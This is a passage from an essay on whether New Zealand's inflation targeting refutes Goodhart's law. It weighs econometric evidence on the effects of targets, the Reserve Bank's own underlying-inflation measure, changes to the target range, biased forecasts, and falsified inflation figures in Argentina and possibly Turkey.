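The regime has survived all this, but with many changes. New Zealand had gone through 13 Policy Targets Agreements by 2017, and McDermott and Williams acknowledge that it has changed its target more often than most. A parliamentary committee that examined the framework in 2008 recommended keeping it unchanged. Governments later added employment to the Bank's objectives, removed it again, and gave the governor's sole authority to a committee. Survival is the least demanding of the three tests, because a government that can widen the range or extend the deadline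 after a miss has little reason to abolish the target.

### The record elsewhere

The averages below are based on Ball and Sheridan's figures for the seven rich countries that adopted targets before 1999. They are for ordinary consumer prices, which were not always the index that the country targeted. They run to 2001, or to 1998 for Finland and Spain, which then adopted the euro.

| Country | Average inflation, 1985 to adoption | Average inflation under the target | Target |
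|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5.4% | 2.6% | 2–3% |
| Britain | 5.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% at first |
| Canada | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1–3% from 1994 |
| Finland | 4.1% | 1.1% | 2% |
| New Zealand | 10.2% | 1.9% | 0–2%, then 0–3% |
| Spain | 5.9% | 2.5% | 3.5–4% at first, then lower |
| Sweden | 5.4% | 1.0% | 2% |

Australia and Britain met their inflation targets. Sweden and Finland undershot theirs by about a percentage point, which matters if a target is a level to hold rather than a ceiling.

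Emerging economies, middle-income countries such as Brazil, Chile and Poland, started from much higher inflation. *Does Inflation Targeting Make a Difference?* (Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel, 2007) finds that inflation in 13 of these countries averaged 18.6% before they adopted targets and 6.0% afterwards, when many were still lowering their targets each year. Once a country, advanced or emerging, had settled on a permanent target, inflation averaged 2.3%.

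Targets did not protect these countries from the surge in inflation after the pandemic. Australian inflation reached 7.8% in December 2022, according to Morningstar's *How the RBA scores on its inflation goal*, against a target of 2 to 3%. It is hard to say whether countries without targets would have done worse, because by then the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank also had inflation targets, and few rich countries remained for comparison.

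### How much of the fall came before the target

In New Zealand, about four-fifths of the fall in inflation came before the first agreement, which the minister and the governor signed in March 1990. Underlying inflation was almost 17% at the start of 1985, about 5% at the signing, and 1.7% by the end of 1991. Even if the target is dated from Douglas's television interview in April 1988, when the rate was around 8%, more than half of the decline had already happened. The Bank lowered inflation with tight policy and ministerial support, and the last few points of the decline came during a recession.

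At the conference where Ball and Sheridan presented their paper, the economist Jose De Gregorio remarked that several countries, like New Zealand, had brought inflation down before adopting a target. Donald Kohn added that governments often introduced a target at the same time as they made the central bank more independent, so the effects of the two reforms are hard to separate.

Supporters of targeting can reply that a target's main purpose is to keep inflation low once it has fallen. Ben Bernanke and colleagues, whom Ball and Sheridan quote, wrote in 1999 that targets help to "lock in" earlier gains. Testing that claim requires a comparison with countries that also brought inflation down but had no target.

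### Ball and Sheridan's comparison

Ball and Sheridan took 20 members of the OECD, leaving out countries with no currency of their own and countries where inflation had recently exceeded 20%. Seven had adopted inflation targets in the 1990s and 13 had not. For each country they calculated average inflation before and after targeting began. For countries without a target they split the period in mid-1993, the average starting date among the seven. They then estimated the equation

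π(after) − π(before) = a₀ + a₁D + e

Here D is 1 for a country with a target and 0 for one without, and e is what the other terms don't explain. The number a₀ is the average change in inflation in countries without a target. The number a₁ is the additional change in countries with one, which is the apparent effect of targeting.

Measured from 1985, inflation fell from 5.84% to 1.88% in the targeting countries and from 3.72% to 1.95% in the others. The falls are 3.96 and 1.77 points, so a₁, the difference between them, is −2.19. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate could vary by chance, is 0.88, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. On this evidence, targeting lowered inflation by more than two points.

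However, the targeting countries also started with higher inflation, and unusually high figures tend to fall even without a change in policy, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Suppose four countries all have a normal inflation rate of 4%, and luck, such as harvests or oil prices, pushes each of them above or below it. A and B have bad luck in the first period and adopt a target that has no effect. In the second period, each country's luck is unrelated to its luck in the first.

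| Country | Target? | First period | Second period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 6% | 5% | −1 |
| B | Yes | 5% | 3% | −2 |
| C | No | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| D | No | 2% | 5% | +3 |

Inflation falls by an average of 1.5 points in A and B and rises by an average of 1.5 points in C and D. The equation gives a₁ = −3, so a useless policy seems to have cut inflation by three points. Ball and Sheridan compare this to a baseball player who starts sleeping beside his bat during a slump and credits the habit when his hitting improves.

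Their remedy is to add each country's initial inflation to the equation:

π(after) − π(before) = a₀ + a₁D + a₂π(before) + e

Now a₁ measures the difference between targeting and non-targeting countries that started from the same level of inflation. For the four imaginary countries, the best fit is a₀ = 4, a₁ = 0 and a₂ = −1. This fit predicts that inflation in each country will return to 4% wherever it began, and that the target has no effect.

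With the real data, a₂ was −0.78. For each extra point of inflation a country had at the start, its inflation fell by an extra 0.78 points on average, whether or not it had a target. The targeting countries began 2.12 points higher than the others, which accounts for 1.65 points (0.78 × 2.12) of the apparent effect of 2.19 and leaves an a₁ of −0.55. If targeting had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about one time in seven.

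Ball and Sheridan looked for other benefits and found none that survived the same correction. In their data, targets did not make inflation or growth steadier, and they did not reduce long-term interest rates. Inflation shocks faded faster in the 1990s than before, but this happened in both groups of countries. The results are imprecise, though. With a standard error of 0.35, the estimate for average inflation is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 1.3 points to a small increase. A reduction of 1.3 points would be large where inflation is around 2%.

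They suggested that countries without targets had followed much the same interest-rate policies as countries with them, and cited a description of the United States as a "covert inflation targeter". On this view, the public target and the reports added little because central banks everywhere had already decided to keep inflation down, not because they were powerless to do so.

### Was high inflation bad luck?

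In a comment printed with Ball and Sheridan's paper, Mark Gertler accepted their criticism of earlier studies but disputed their correction. If high inflation leads a country to adopt a target, and the target then brings inflation down, the fall will appear in the second equation as an effect of high initial inflation, not of the target. Gertler also thought the comparison group unsuitable. Eight of its 13 countries were preparing to join the euro, under policies close to inflation targeting, and Norway had tied its currency to that of Sweden, which had a target. Ball answered that he and Sheridan had tried many other ways of grouping the countries without finding a significant effect.

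Geraats (2012), in *The Effect of Inflation Targeting*, used a simulation to show how serious Gertler's first objection could be. Ten imaginary countries have no target and average inflation of 2% in the first period. Ten others start at 4% because of some lasting weakness, adopt a target and come down to 2%, so the true effect is −2. Over 100,000 runs, the second equation's estimate averaged −1 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 73% of them. When Geraats halved the size of the random shocks, that share was still 63%. With these smaller shocks, the simple equation without initial inflation gave the correct −2 on average, and its estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero in every run.

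The second equation goes wrong here because nearly all the countries that start with high inflation also adopt a target. It cannot separate the effect of high initial inflation from the effect of the target, so it attributes part of the fall in inflation to each.

Which equation to trust depends on why inflation was initially high. Ball and Sheridan's correction is needed if the cause was a run of bad luck. But if the cause was something lasting, such as weak institutions, inflation would not have fallen by itself and the correction hides a real effect. Geraats points out that the initial figures are averages over at least five years and in some cases as many as 30, which is a long time for bad luck to last. Similarly, Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel cite a 2004 study in which Hyvonen found that inflation rates in the rich countries had moved apart in earlier decades, so they had no standing tendency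 to converge.

Geraats is probably right about luck. Policy caused New Zealand's inflation in the 1970s and 1980s, and 15 years of it was unlikely to end by chance. But that does not prove that the target ended it. Ball and Sheridan's figures show that inflation also fell in countries that had high inflation and no target. The average fell from 10.6 to 3.5% in Portugal, from 5.7 to 3.3% in Italy and from 4.9 to 2.2% in Norway. Portugal and Italy had to reduce inflation to qualify for the euro, so their falls were not luck either. The economist Michael Bordo argued at the conference that the important change of the 1980s and 1990s was a greater emphasis on controlling inflation, and that inflation targeting was secondary.

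### Wider comparisons

Later studies added more countries, and their results depend heavily on which countries they compare. Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel used quarterly data from 1989 to 2004 to study 21 countries with targets, 13 of them emerging economies, and 13 rich countries without targets. When they applied Ball and Sheridan's second equation, which adjusts for starting inflation, the targeting countries had inflation about one percentage point higher than the others. This was a severe comparison because it set Brazil and Colombia against Germany and the United States.

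They then followed the countries quarter by quarter. When the comparison group included the targeting countries' own years before adoption, a target lowered annual inflation by 0.46 percentage points immediately. About 90% of any change carried over into the next quarter, so the effect grew over time to 0.457 ÷ (1 − 0.904), or 4.8 points. A comparison with those earlier years alone gave 5 points. When the comparison group was only the 13 countries without targets, which had the world's most successful central banks, there was no significant difference.

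A fairer test for emerging economies is to compare them with one another. Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel report two such attempts from 2005. The International Monetary Fund applied the same kind of equation as Ball and Sheridan's to 13 developing countries with targets and 22 without, and found that targeting reduced inflation by 4.8 percentage points. Vega and Winkelried matched 23 targeting countries, rich and developing, with similar ones from a pool of 86, and estimated a reduction of 2.6 to 4.8 points. These large effects are plausible because a government with a poor reputation has more to gain from a public commitment than Germany did.

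More recent work is less favourable. *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting*, by Bhalla, Bhasin and Loungani, summarises a study they published in 2023. Average inflation fell in all nine of the earliest adopters in the three years after they introduced a target. But when the three economists repeated Ball and Sheridan's analysis with later data, initial inflation still explained the falls, equally well in emerging and rich economies. They also take seriously Kenneth Rogoff's argument that globalisation held prices down everywhere.

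They then examined countries one at a time using *synthetic control*. For each country that adopted a target, this method combines countries that did not into an artificial twin that resembles the real country and had similar inflation before the change. The estimated effect of the target is the difference between the real country's inflation and the twin's after the change. Targeting significantly lowered inflation in six of 23 cases.

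Luck probably doesn't explain all six. If each of the 23 tests had a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm, we would expect about one. The other 17 results justify the conclusion that credit for inflation targeting "has run ahead of the evidence", but they don't prove that targets failed in those countries, because a twin is never exact and a modest effect is easy to miss.

### Effects on what people expect

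The case for a causal effect is stronger for expectations. If a target anchors them, forecasts of future inflation should react less to recent inflation. Ball and Sheridan measured this with OECD forecasts. From 1985 until targeting began, one extra point of inflation raised the forecast for the following year by 0.71 points in both groups of countries. Afterwards the figure was 0.43 in countries with targets and 0.66 in the others. Because the two groups started with the same figure, regression to the mean is a less likely explanation than it was for inflation itself. However, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

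Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel cite three studies from the early 2000s in which inflation shocks moved expectations less in countries with targets than in countries without, especially expectations for years further ahead. They found no strong evidence that expected inflation drops as soon as a country announces a target. People seem to have waited to see whether the central bank was serious about the target.

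New Zealand provides a more direct test, because its governments have changed the target. McDermott and Williams report that long-run expectations rose immediately when the 2002 agreement lifted the range from 0–3% to 1–3%. The change followed a political argument about whether policy was holding back growth, so an inflation shock is unlikely to explain both the new range and the rise in expectations. The rise that followed the 1996 agreement was too small to distinguish from chance. The 2002 episode is good evidence that people paid attention to the published target itself, because a general reputation for toughness would not have changed so quickly.

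Razzak also credits the Bank's credibility for New Zealand's record, because in 35 years of data the Bank's inflation-adjusted interest rate shows no correlation with inflation, whereas some measures of expectations explain about 40% of it. Razzak takes this as a puzzle about how monetary policy works at all, but good policy could itself remove the correlation. If a school caretaker turns the boiler up on cold days and down on warm ones, the classrooms stay at a steady temperature, and a logbook will show no connection between the dial setting and the room temperature. The link disappears from the record because the caretaker uses it well. Goodhart's original wording describes this kind of disappearance, though here it does no harm. The Bank made forecasting errors, so it was less skilful than this caretaker, and the missing correlation can't settle whether its policy worked.

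### What a weak effect would mean for the argument

If Ball and Sheridan are right that adopting a target made no difference to inflation in rich countries, Premise 2 is false as it stands, and a defender of Goodhart's law could say that inflation targeting never tested the law. The CPI may have remained a good measure because the target exerted so little pressure that nobody had a reason to interfere with the index.

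That reply works if inflation fell by itself, through globalisation or good luck, but not if central banks without a formal target were trying just as hard to lower it, as their behaviour suggests. Ball and Sheridan found that short-term interest rates were about as variable in countries without a target as in countries with one. New Zealand's Bank was also acting on inflation when it raised its rate by more than five points in 19 months. If the Federal Reserve of the 1990s set policy to control inflation without announcing a number, inflation was still its target in the sense that matters for the popular wording. The null result would then add countries without formal targets to the counterexample.

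Rescuing the argument this way also weakens it, because the features that made New Zealand's system look like a hard test can no longer support it. The contract, the published range and the threat of dismissal put personal pressure on the governor, and covert targeters had none of them. If those features barely affected inflation, they may also have barely affected anyone's temptation to tamper with the figure. The evidence from expectations and the early results for emerging economies suggest that the published number had some effect, but neither shows how much pressure it put on officials.

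The premise is easier to defend if it claims only that central banks aimed at low inflation and that inflation stayed low on average. Central banks also allowed themselves to miss the target. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand accepted inflation of 7.3% in 2022 and still had its target afterwards. A bank that can tolerate a public miss of that size has little reason to disguise one.

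## Whether the inflation figure was gamed

Premise 3 of the counterexample is that nobody gamed the inflation figure. New Zealand's record seems at first to count against this. For much of the 1990s, the Reserve Bank itself calculated the inflation rate used to judge its governor, and governments twice raised the target after inflation had run high. In other countries, governments have pressured the statisticians who compile the figures.

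### Four things that can look alike

Officials whose inflation rate is above target have four options, each of which leaves different evidence. They can falsify the figure, change how inflation is measured so that the figure comes out lower, persuade whoever set the target to raise it, or report the true figure and explain why they missed the target.

| What officials do | What would identify it |
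|---|---|
| Falsify the statistic | Prices collected by outsiders rise much faster than the official index for years. Statisticians lose their posts, or the agency stops publishing individual prices. |
| Choose a kinder statistic | Officials switch index, or leave items out, after the old figure has moved against them. Outsiders cannot reproduce the result. |
| Move the target | The index stays the same, but the range or the deadline changes while inflation is outside it. |
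| Miss honestly | The official figure is off target, outside estimates roughly agree with it, and the central bank reports the miss. |

Falsifying the inflation statistic is always gaming. Choosing a more favorable one is harder to judge, because there are often good reasons to leave something out of an index, even when the exclusion is also convenient. Moving the target makes a record look better than it is, but it doesn't distort the index, so anyone can still compare inflation with the old range.

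### The rate the Reserve Bank calculated for itself

Statistics New Zealand, the government's statistics agency, compiled the CPI, and the Reserve Bank does not seem to have seen the results early. *Inflation targeting in New Zealand, 1988-2000* (Brash, 2000) describes the Bank's embarrassment in January 2000, when it raised its interest rate less than two hours before the Government Statistician announced that inflation had been well below the Bank's published estimate. The Bank would probably not have chosen that morning if it had known the figure.

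In the early and mid-1990s, however, the target in practice was *underlying inflation*, which was CPI inflation minus the direct effects of shocks outside the Bank's control. The agreements between minister and governor allowed for these shocks, and from December 1990 the Bank had to calculate and publish their direct effect on prices. According to *Strategic Choices in Inflation Targeting*, underlying inflation "became the operational target".

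*Part IV. New Zealand* (1997), a chapter in a study of inflation targeting published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists what the Bank left out:

- It always excluded interest costs, which rose whenever the Bank tightened policy, using a series from Statistics New Zealand.
- It excluded changes in indirect taxes and in government and council charges if it judged that they moved the CPI by at least a quarter of a percentage point over twelve months.
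- It excluded oil price changes in 1990–91 and again in 1994, and timber prices in 1993–94, under a clause about large swings in import and export prices.

The Bank first made such a change in the middle of a target period. It was aiming for inflation of 3 to 5% in December 1990. Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, oil prices jumped, and in October the Bank announced that the range would apply to the CPI without oil. Inflation including oil was 4.9%, so the Bank would have hit its original target without the change.

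The New York study accepts that a small trading country needs exceptions of this kind, since forcing inflation back into a narrow range after every oil shock would badly disrupt output. But it objects that the Bank decided on the exceptions itself and so defined the measure of its own success, which "undermines the seeming impartiality of the mechanism" for holding it to account. The calculation also could not be written down in advance. The Bank conceded in August 1991 that it could not give a single, comprehensive definition of underlying inflation, because it could not know what the next shock would be. The first agreement had at least required a second price index that outsiders could check, but the agreement of December 1992 dropped the clause that relied on it.

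The Bank therefore had the means to game the figure. The two inflation rates reported in the New York study help somewhat in judging whether it did.

| Year to | CPI inflation | Underlying inflation |
|---|---|---|
| December 1991 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| March 1992 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| June 1995 | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| September 1996 | 2.4% | 2.3% |

The adjustment raised the figure when interest rates were falling and lowered it after they had risen, as mechanically excluding mortgage costs would. This is mildly reassuring, but in 1991 the Bank was worried about inflation falling below its interim range, so the adjusted figure was more convenient in every row.

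The breaches are better evidence. In June 1995 underlying inflation exceeded the limit by 0.2 points. The Bank's threshold for excluding a tax change was 0.25 points, so one more exclusion of the smallest size it used would have brought the figure back inside the range. The bad weather behind the breach might have justified one, because the agreement had an exception for natural disasters. The Bank never used that exception. It reported the breach, then reported more in 1996, and Brash went through two formal reviews of his performance as a result. If the Bank had been willing to manipulate the figure to protect its governor, it would probably have done so then.

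This evidence cannot rule out gaming on a smaller scale. Underlying inflation for the year to March 1995 was 1.9%, and the Bank had excluded oil price changes in 1994, so an exclusion may have kept that figure under the limit. Each of the Bank's exclusions could be defensible, and together they could still favour the Bank.

The exclusions also prevented one kind of gaming. A government that wants a lower CPI can cut a sales tax or freeze the charges it sets. Underlying inflation left out large cuts as well as large increases, so neither would have improved the Bank's measured performance.

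### How the practice ended

McDermott and Williams, writing as officials of the Bank, later admitted that deciding what to include became increasingly difficult, and that the Bank was open to the criticism "that we could manipulate the calculation in order to meet our objective", although it received little such criticism.

In *Inflation targeting*, Sherwin traces the practice to how the Bank presented its target. To convince the public that it was serious, the Bank treated the edges of the range as hard limits, which some people compared to electric fences. Inflation of 2.1% counted as a failure even though 2.0% was a success, and Sherwin says this encouraged "a search for precision" in measuring underlying inflation.

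The minister and the governor removed the Bank's discretion in two steps. The agreement of December 1997 set the target using the CPI without credit services, an index that Statistics New Zealand published. Two years later, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Policy Targets Agreement* used the CPI "as published by Statistics New Zealand". It acknowledged that inflation would sometimes fall outside the range, and required the Bank to explain why and how it would respond.

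The Bank could still blame a miss on an oil shock or a tax rise, but only after publishing a figure that somebody else had calculated. It had previously subtracted the shock before publishing, so a reader who doubted the adjustment had to rebuild the number. Readers could now see the whole miss and decide how much of it to excuse. The drawback was that the Bank had more misses to explain.

The CPI itself had also changed. Haworth, Kostanyan and Laxton (2019), in *Transparent Monetary Policy*, note that amendments in 1993 and 1999 reduced the part played by housing and mortgage costs, and the Bank had worked with Statistics New Zealand on a review of the index in the late 1990s. The amendments helped the Bank because raising interest rates now added less to measured inflation. It is hard to call this gaming, because the first agreement had identified the same flaw in the index in March 1990,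 before the Bank had any record to protect.

### Moving the range

Over 22 years, the middle of the target range rose from 1% to 2%.

| Agreement | Target | Midpoint | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1990 | 0–2% | 1% | Inflation was about 5% and falling |
| December 1996 | 0–3% | 1.5% | Inflation had been slightly above 2% all year |
| September 2002 | 1–3% on average over the medium term | 2% | Inflation had averaged more than 2.5% for three years |
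| 2012 | 1–3%, with a focus on 2% | 2% | Expected inflation had been near the top of the band |

The changes to the target can easily look like attempts to make it easier to meet, because the midpoint rose twice, both times after inflation had been well above it. The 1996 change came out of coalition talks between the National Party and New Zealand First, a populist party that had campaigned for exporters hurt by the strong currency. During the talks, a business columnist complained that politicians could change the targets on a whim. Inflation was 2.4% in the year to December, which was above the old range but comfortably within the new one. In 2002 the New Zealand Business Roundtable's *RBNZ Must Act Against Inflation Expectations* warned that people might take the new band as a sign of easier policy to come. Inflation of 2% a year raises prices by about 22% in a decade, and Reddell still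 wants to return to 0–2%, which he argues in Croaking Cassandra's *Consulting on the Remit* is much closer to the law's wording, "a stable general level of prices".

The opposite reading is that experience showed the first target to be badly designed. *Strategic Choices in Inflation Targeting* reports simulations in which the Bank's economists estimated how often inflation would be within a band six to eight quarters ahead. For a band of one point either side of the midpoint, as in the original range, the chance was between 50 and 75%, depending on how aggressively the Bank moved interest rates. For a band of a point and a half either side, it was between 66 and 92%. With the narrower band, a governor would have to accept large swings in interest rates and the currency, or miss the target at least a quarter of the time.

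This is a good argument for a wider range, but not for a higher one. The Labour Party had proposed −1 to 3%, which would have given the Bank even more room while leaving the midpoint at 1%. The coalition added room only at the top, so the 1996 change partly fixed a range that was too narrow and partly loosened the goal itself.

The Bank does not seem to have asked for the wider range. Brash had complained in October 1995 that aiming at 1.8 or 1.9% left no room for error, but in June 1996 he warned publicly that a wider range carried "real risks". *Strategic Choices in Inflation Targeting* calls the change "essentially politically driven", though it also says the Bank was very comfortable with the result.

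The 2002 change is harder to classify because it made the numerical target stricter but made failure harder to establish. It narrowed the band by raising the floor and leaving the ceiling where it was. At the same time, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *New Reserve Bank Policy Targets Agreement* replaced annual increases with future inflation "on average over the medium term". The New Zealand Treasury's *Treasury Advice On RBNZ Policy Targets Agreement* had suggested thinking of the objective as an average, which makes sense because policy works slowly. But no single figure can show that a bank has missed an average over an unspecified period.

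The 2012 agreement tightened the target. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had been content with inflation near 3% but now had to aim for 2%, which made its later record look worse. Inflation fell from 1.6% to zero during a premature tightening that began in 2014. The pandemic caused the largest miss, but it did not lead to a higher target. In *Supporting New Zealand's economic stability*, its advice to the minister after its first formal review of the new framework, the Bank concluded that flexible inflation targeting remained appropriate. By then the minister alone set the target, so the governor no longer signed the document that defined it.

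### Whether other countries loosened their targets

In *Moving targets?*, Borio and Chavaz (2025) built a database of the inflation-targeting rules of 26 central banks, 11 in advanced economies and 15 in emerging ones. They scored how much freedom each bank's official documents gave it in each year. A bank with no freedom would have to hit a consumer price target within one or two years and would have no other objective. They scored only the written rules, so a bank's actual behaviour may have been looser or stricter.

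They found that the numerical targets had become stricter while the deadlines had become vaguer. Central banks narrowed their target ranges or replaced them with single points. By 2008 those in advanced economies had largely given up escape clauses and targets for core inflation. Seven of the 11 now have the strictest kind of target, a single point for the full index with no exceptions. All 11 state their deadlines only in words, such as "over the medium term". Emerging economies changed less and more often keep a range with a specific, shorter deadline.

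New Zealand's history fits this pattern closely. Central banks gave up exclusions and wide target ranges, which a bank looking for a flattering number would want to keep, and this is evidence against widespread gaming of the figure. They gained flexibility instead by allowing more time to reach the target. Borio and Chavaz suggest that banks could do this because people had come to trust the target, and they point out that a tighter number with a longer horizon can leave a bank with more freedom overall. A bank has less need to tamper with the current figure if it can always say that inflation will return to target later.

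Argentina and Turkey are not among the countries they list, so the database leaves out two of the best-known disputes over official inflation figures.

### Argentina, Turkey and the United States

| Case | Inflation target in force? | Who had a motive | Who controlled the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, from 2007 | No | The government, which owed debt linked to the index | The government, once it had replaced senior statisticians |
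| Turkey, in the 2020s | Yes, 5% | The government, which wanted low interest rates and paid wages and pensions linked to inflation | A statistics office whose head the president appoints |
| United States, August 2025 | Yes, 2% | The president, who objected to weak employment figures | A statistics bureau whose head the president dismissed |

Argentina is the clearest case of falsification. In early 2007 the government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics institute, INDEC. She had resisted demands from the commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, for confidential details of the shops surveyed. Official inflation then stayed around 10% while private estimates were 20% or more. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. His indices matched official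 inflation well in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina his rate was nearly three times the official one. In 2011 the government fined private consultants who published their own estimates, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured the country over its data.

Argentina's central bank targeted the money supply at the time, not inflation. The government had a more direct motive to understate inflation, because it owed a large amount of debt whose value rose with the CPI. Each percentage point missing from official inflation saved it money.

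Argentina had no inflation target when it falsified its inflation figure. A new government rebuilt INDEC in 2016 and introduced inflation targeting the following year. Inflation in 2017 was about 25%, against a target of 12 to 17%. Officials did not falsify the index, but in December 2017 they raised the next year's target from 10% to 15%, and in 2018 they abandoned inflation targeting.

Turkey is a more serious problem for premise 3, because it has had a formal inflation target since 2006. Official inflation peaked at 85.5% in October 2022. ENAG, a group of academics, put the rate at 185%, and the Istanbul Chamber of Commerce's index showed about 109%. These gaps are weaker evidence than Cavallo's, since the Istanbul index covers only one city and ENAG's methods are themselves in dispute. But there were other warning signs. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan replaced the head of the statistics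 office in January 2022, weeks after it had reported inflation of 36%, and later that year the office stopped publishing the average prices of individual items.

If someone did hold the figure down, the 5% target was probably not the reason. A central bank gains little from reporting inflation of 85% instead of 109%, since both are far above the target. The government had stronger motives. Public-sector pay and pensions rise with official inflation, and Erdoğan had pressed the central bank to cut interest rates while inflation was rising. He dismissed three of its governors between July 2019 and March 2021.

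US President Donald Trump dismissed Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner Erika McEntarfer on 1 August 2025, after the bureau reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs. Trump said the figures were rigged but gave no evidence. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, said a commissioner has no means of rigging them. The dispute was about employment, but the bureau also compiles the CPI. The Federal Reserve targets a different index, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles using many prices from the CPI. The Federal Reserve controls neither agency and had no part in the dismissal.

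New Zealand solved its problem by taking the calculation away from the central bank. This protects the figure from the official whose performance it measures, but a government can have its own reasons to want a different number, so statisticians need to be independent of both the central bank and the government.

The three cases also suggest that an inflation target is not the main incentive to game the figure. In Argentina, and perhaps in Turkey, the incentive came from payments that rose automatically with the index. That incentive is more like the bonus Goodhart once proposed for central bankers than the reviews Brash faced. If the suspicions about Turkey are right, premise 3 is false as a claim about every country with a target. But the counterexample needs only one country where the figure was not gamed, and New Zealand has been a good candidate since 1997.

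### The forecast, which the central bank does control

A central bank still produces its own inflation forecast, which guides its policy and helps outsiders judge whether that policy was reasonable. investingLive quotes McDermott in 2015 as saying that it is "not sufficient to look at inflation outcomes alone" when assessing the Bank. Ford, Kendall and Richardson (2015) likewise want a central bank to use all relevant information and learn from its forecast errors. Looking beyond outcomes is fair to a governor hit by an oil shock, but it places more weight on a figure that no statistics agency compiles. A bank reluctant to raise rates can publish a forecast that inflation will fall by itself. As Sherwin notes, Svensson's "inflation forecast targeting" therefore depends on a credible or unbiased forecast.

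Christainsen (1997), in *The Role of Forecasting in Meeting Inflation Targets*, compared 13 of the Bank's forecasts, made between February 1992 and March 1995, with underlying inflation six quarters later. Twelve were too low, and inflation was on average about 0.4 points higher than forecast. If the forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of at least 12 being too low would be about 1 in 585. Forecasts made a few months apart share the same mistakes, so the real chance is higher, but the pattern is still striking. The Bank did not forecast the first breach until June 1995, near the end of the quarter in which it happened, although some private forecasters had predicted it earlier.

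A low inflation forecast was convenient for the Bank, because forecasting a breach of the target would have obliged it to tighten policy further or explain why it had not. The Bank's own review, *The Reserve Bank's forecasting performance*, acknowledges that the Bank's inflation forecasts since 1994 had tended to be too low, but offers more innocent explanations. It attributes the errors of the mid-1990s to underestimating growth and overestimating how fast the economy could grow without pushing up prices, and those from 1998 onwards mainly to wrong assumptions about the exchange rate.

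The first explanation is plausible. New Zealand had just reformed its labour market and much else, and nobody knew how fast the economy could now grow. The Bank also raised interest rates in 1994 before underlying inflation had increased, which it would not have done if it were using its forecasts as an excuse to wait. In June 1996, with the governor's performance under review, it predicted that inflation would reach 2.6% in the third quarter. The actual figure was 2.3%, so the Bank was too pessimistic even when it had the most reason to forecast low inflation. Still, the Bank needed a second explanation when its errors continued in the same direction, and Razzak found the same bias in statements up to 2025. Wishful thinking could explain these errors without any intent to deceive.

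The meaning of the forecast also changed. By the late 1990s the Bank was working out what monetary conditions would keep inflation at the midpoint of the range over the next two to three years. Its model calculated a path for interest rates that would bring inflation back to target, so the inflation forecast ended near the target in almost any state of the economy. The forecast had become a target and was no longer much of a measure, as the popular wording of Goodhart's law predicts. The useful information was now in the interest-rate path, which the Bank began to publish in 1997, as Haworth and colleagues describe. A reader who thinks those interest rates are too low to bring inflation down has reason to doubt the inflation forecast.

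## Whether inflation is the goal or a proxy for it

Premise 4 of the counterexample is that Goodhart's law applies to the inflation figure. Under the popular wording it plainly does, because that wording covers every measure. Goodhart's original wording covers only regularities that somebody relies on for control. If inflation is itself what people want to control, there is no link between a proxy and a goal that could collapse, so the success of inflation targets does not count against Goodhart's original law.

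### Davies's case that inflation is the outcome itself

Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that Goodhart's law concerns policy based on proxies for the "internal states of complex systems", which nobody can observe directly. He gives three examples that fall outside it. A thermostat measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. A government trying to eliminate smallpox can judge its progress by counting infections, however complicated the spread of the disease. Central banks have mostly given up intermediate targets such as the money supply and now target inflation directly. Davies accepts that targeting inflation causes problems, but says they are not the kind Goodhart encountered. He advises targeting what you care about, even if something related is easier to measure.

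Davies's later post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, makes the stronger claim that an organisation's inputs and outputs are "not proxies for anything and they can't be gamed", because people care directly about the resources it uses up and the results it exists to produce. Goodhart's law applies to the measures in between, which managers need only when they try to direct how a unit does its work. New Zealand's 1989 Act fits his recommendation well, since the minister and the governor agreed on a result and the governor decided how to achieve it.

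Davies calls the CPI controversial and inaccurate, but treats its inaccuracy as a separate problem from Goodhart's law. A clock that runs five minutes fast will still be five minutes fast after somebody starts using it to catch trains. Goodhart's law would apply only if the error grew because people relied on the clock.

### The objection that nobody observes the outcome

One of Davies's readers replied that people measure almost everything indirectly. For example, they can count only the smallpox cases that somebody detects or reports. The reader said that testing less would reduce detected cases, and that threatening anyone who reported a case would reduce reported ones. The reader also called the CPI an indirect and imperfect measure of anything, let alone inflation.

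This objection refutes the claim that outputs can't be gamed. Suppose the head teacher moves the thermometer from the corridor into a classroom. It now measures the outcome the head teacher wants, but the caretaker can still put a lamp under it. Argentina's government falsified its inflation figures, which are an output in this sense. Davies was more careful in the first post, conceding that targeting the right thing does not guarantee success and that gaming is a much wider problem than Goodhart's law.

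However, if the CPI is a proxy, central banks have targeted a proxy for more than 30 years. If it had stayed reliable throughout, that would be evidence against both the popular version of Goodhart's law and a strict reading of his original wording. So a critic who says that everything is a proxy can't also dismiss New Zealand as irrelevant.

Three assumptions connect the CPI to people's welfare: the published index measures the cost of living, a steady cost of living amounts to price stability, and price stability makes people better off. Each can be inaccurate for reasons unrelated to the target. Goodhart's law predicts specifically that an assumption will become less accurate *because* a central bank relies on it.

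### From the index to the cost of living

The change in the cost of living is the extra income people would need to be as well off at the new prices as they were at the old ones. Boskin, Dulberger and colleagues (1997) use this definition to assess the American CPI in *The CPI Commission*. They had served on a commission, appointed by the Senate's finance committee, that concluded the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6 points.

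| Source of error | Example | Overstatement, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers switch between kinds of goods | Buying chicken when beef becomes dearer | 0.15 |
| Shoppers switch between versions of one good | Buying a different variety of apple | 0.25 |
| Shoppers move to cheaper shops | A $200 video recorder costs $160 at a discount chain | 0.10 |
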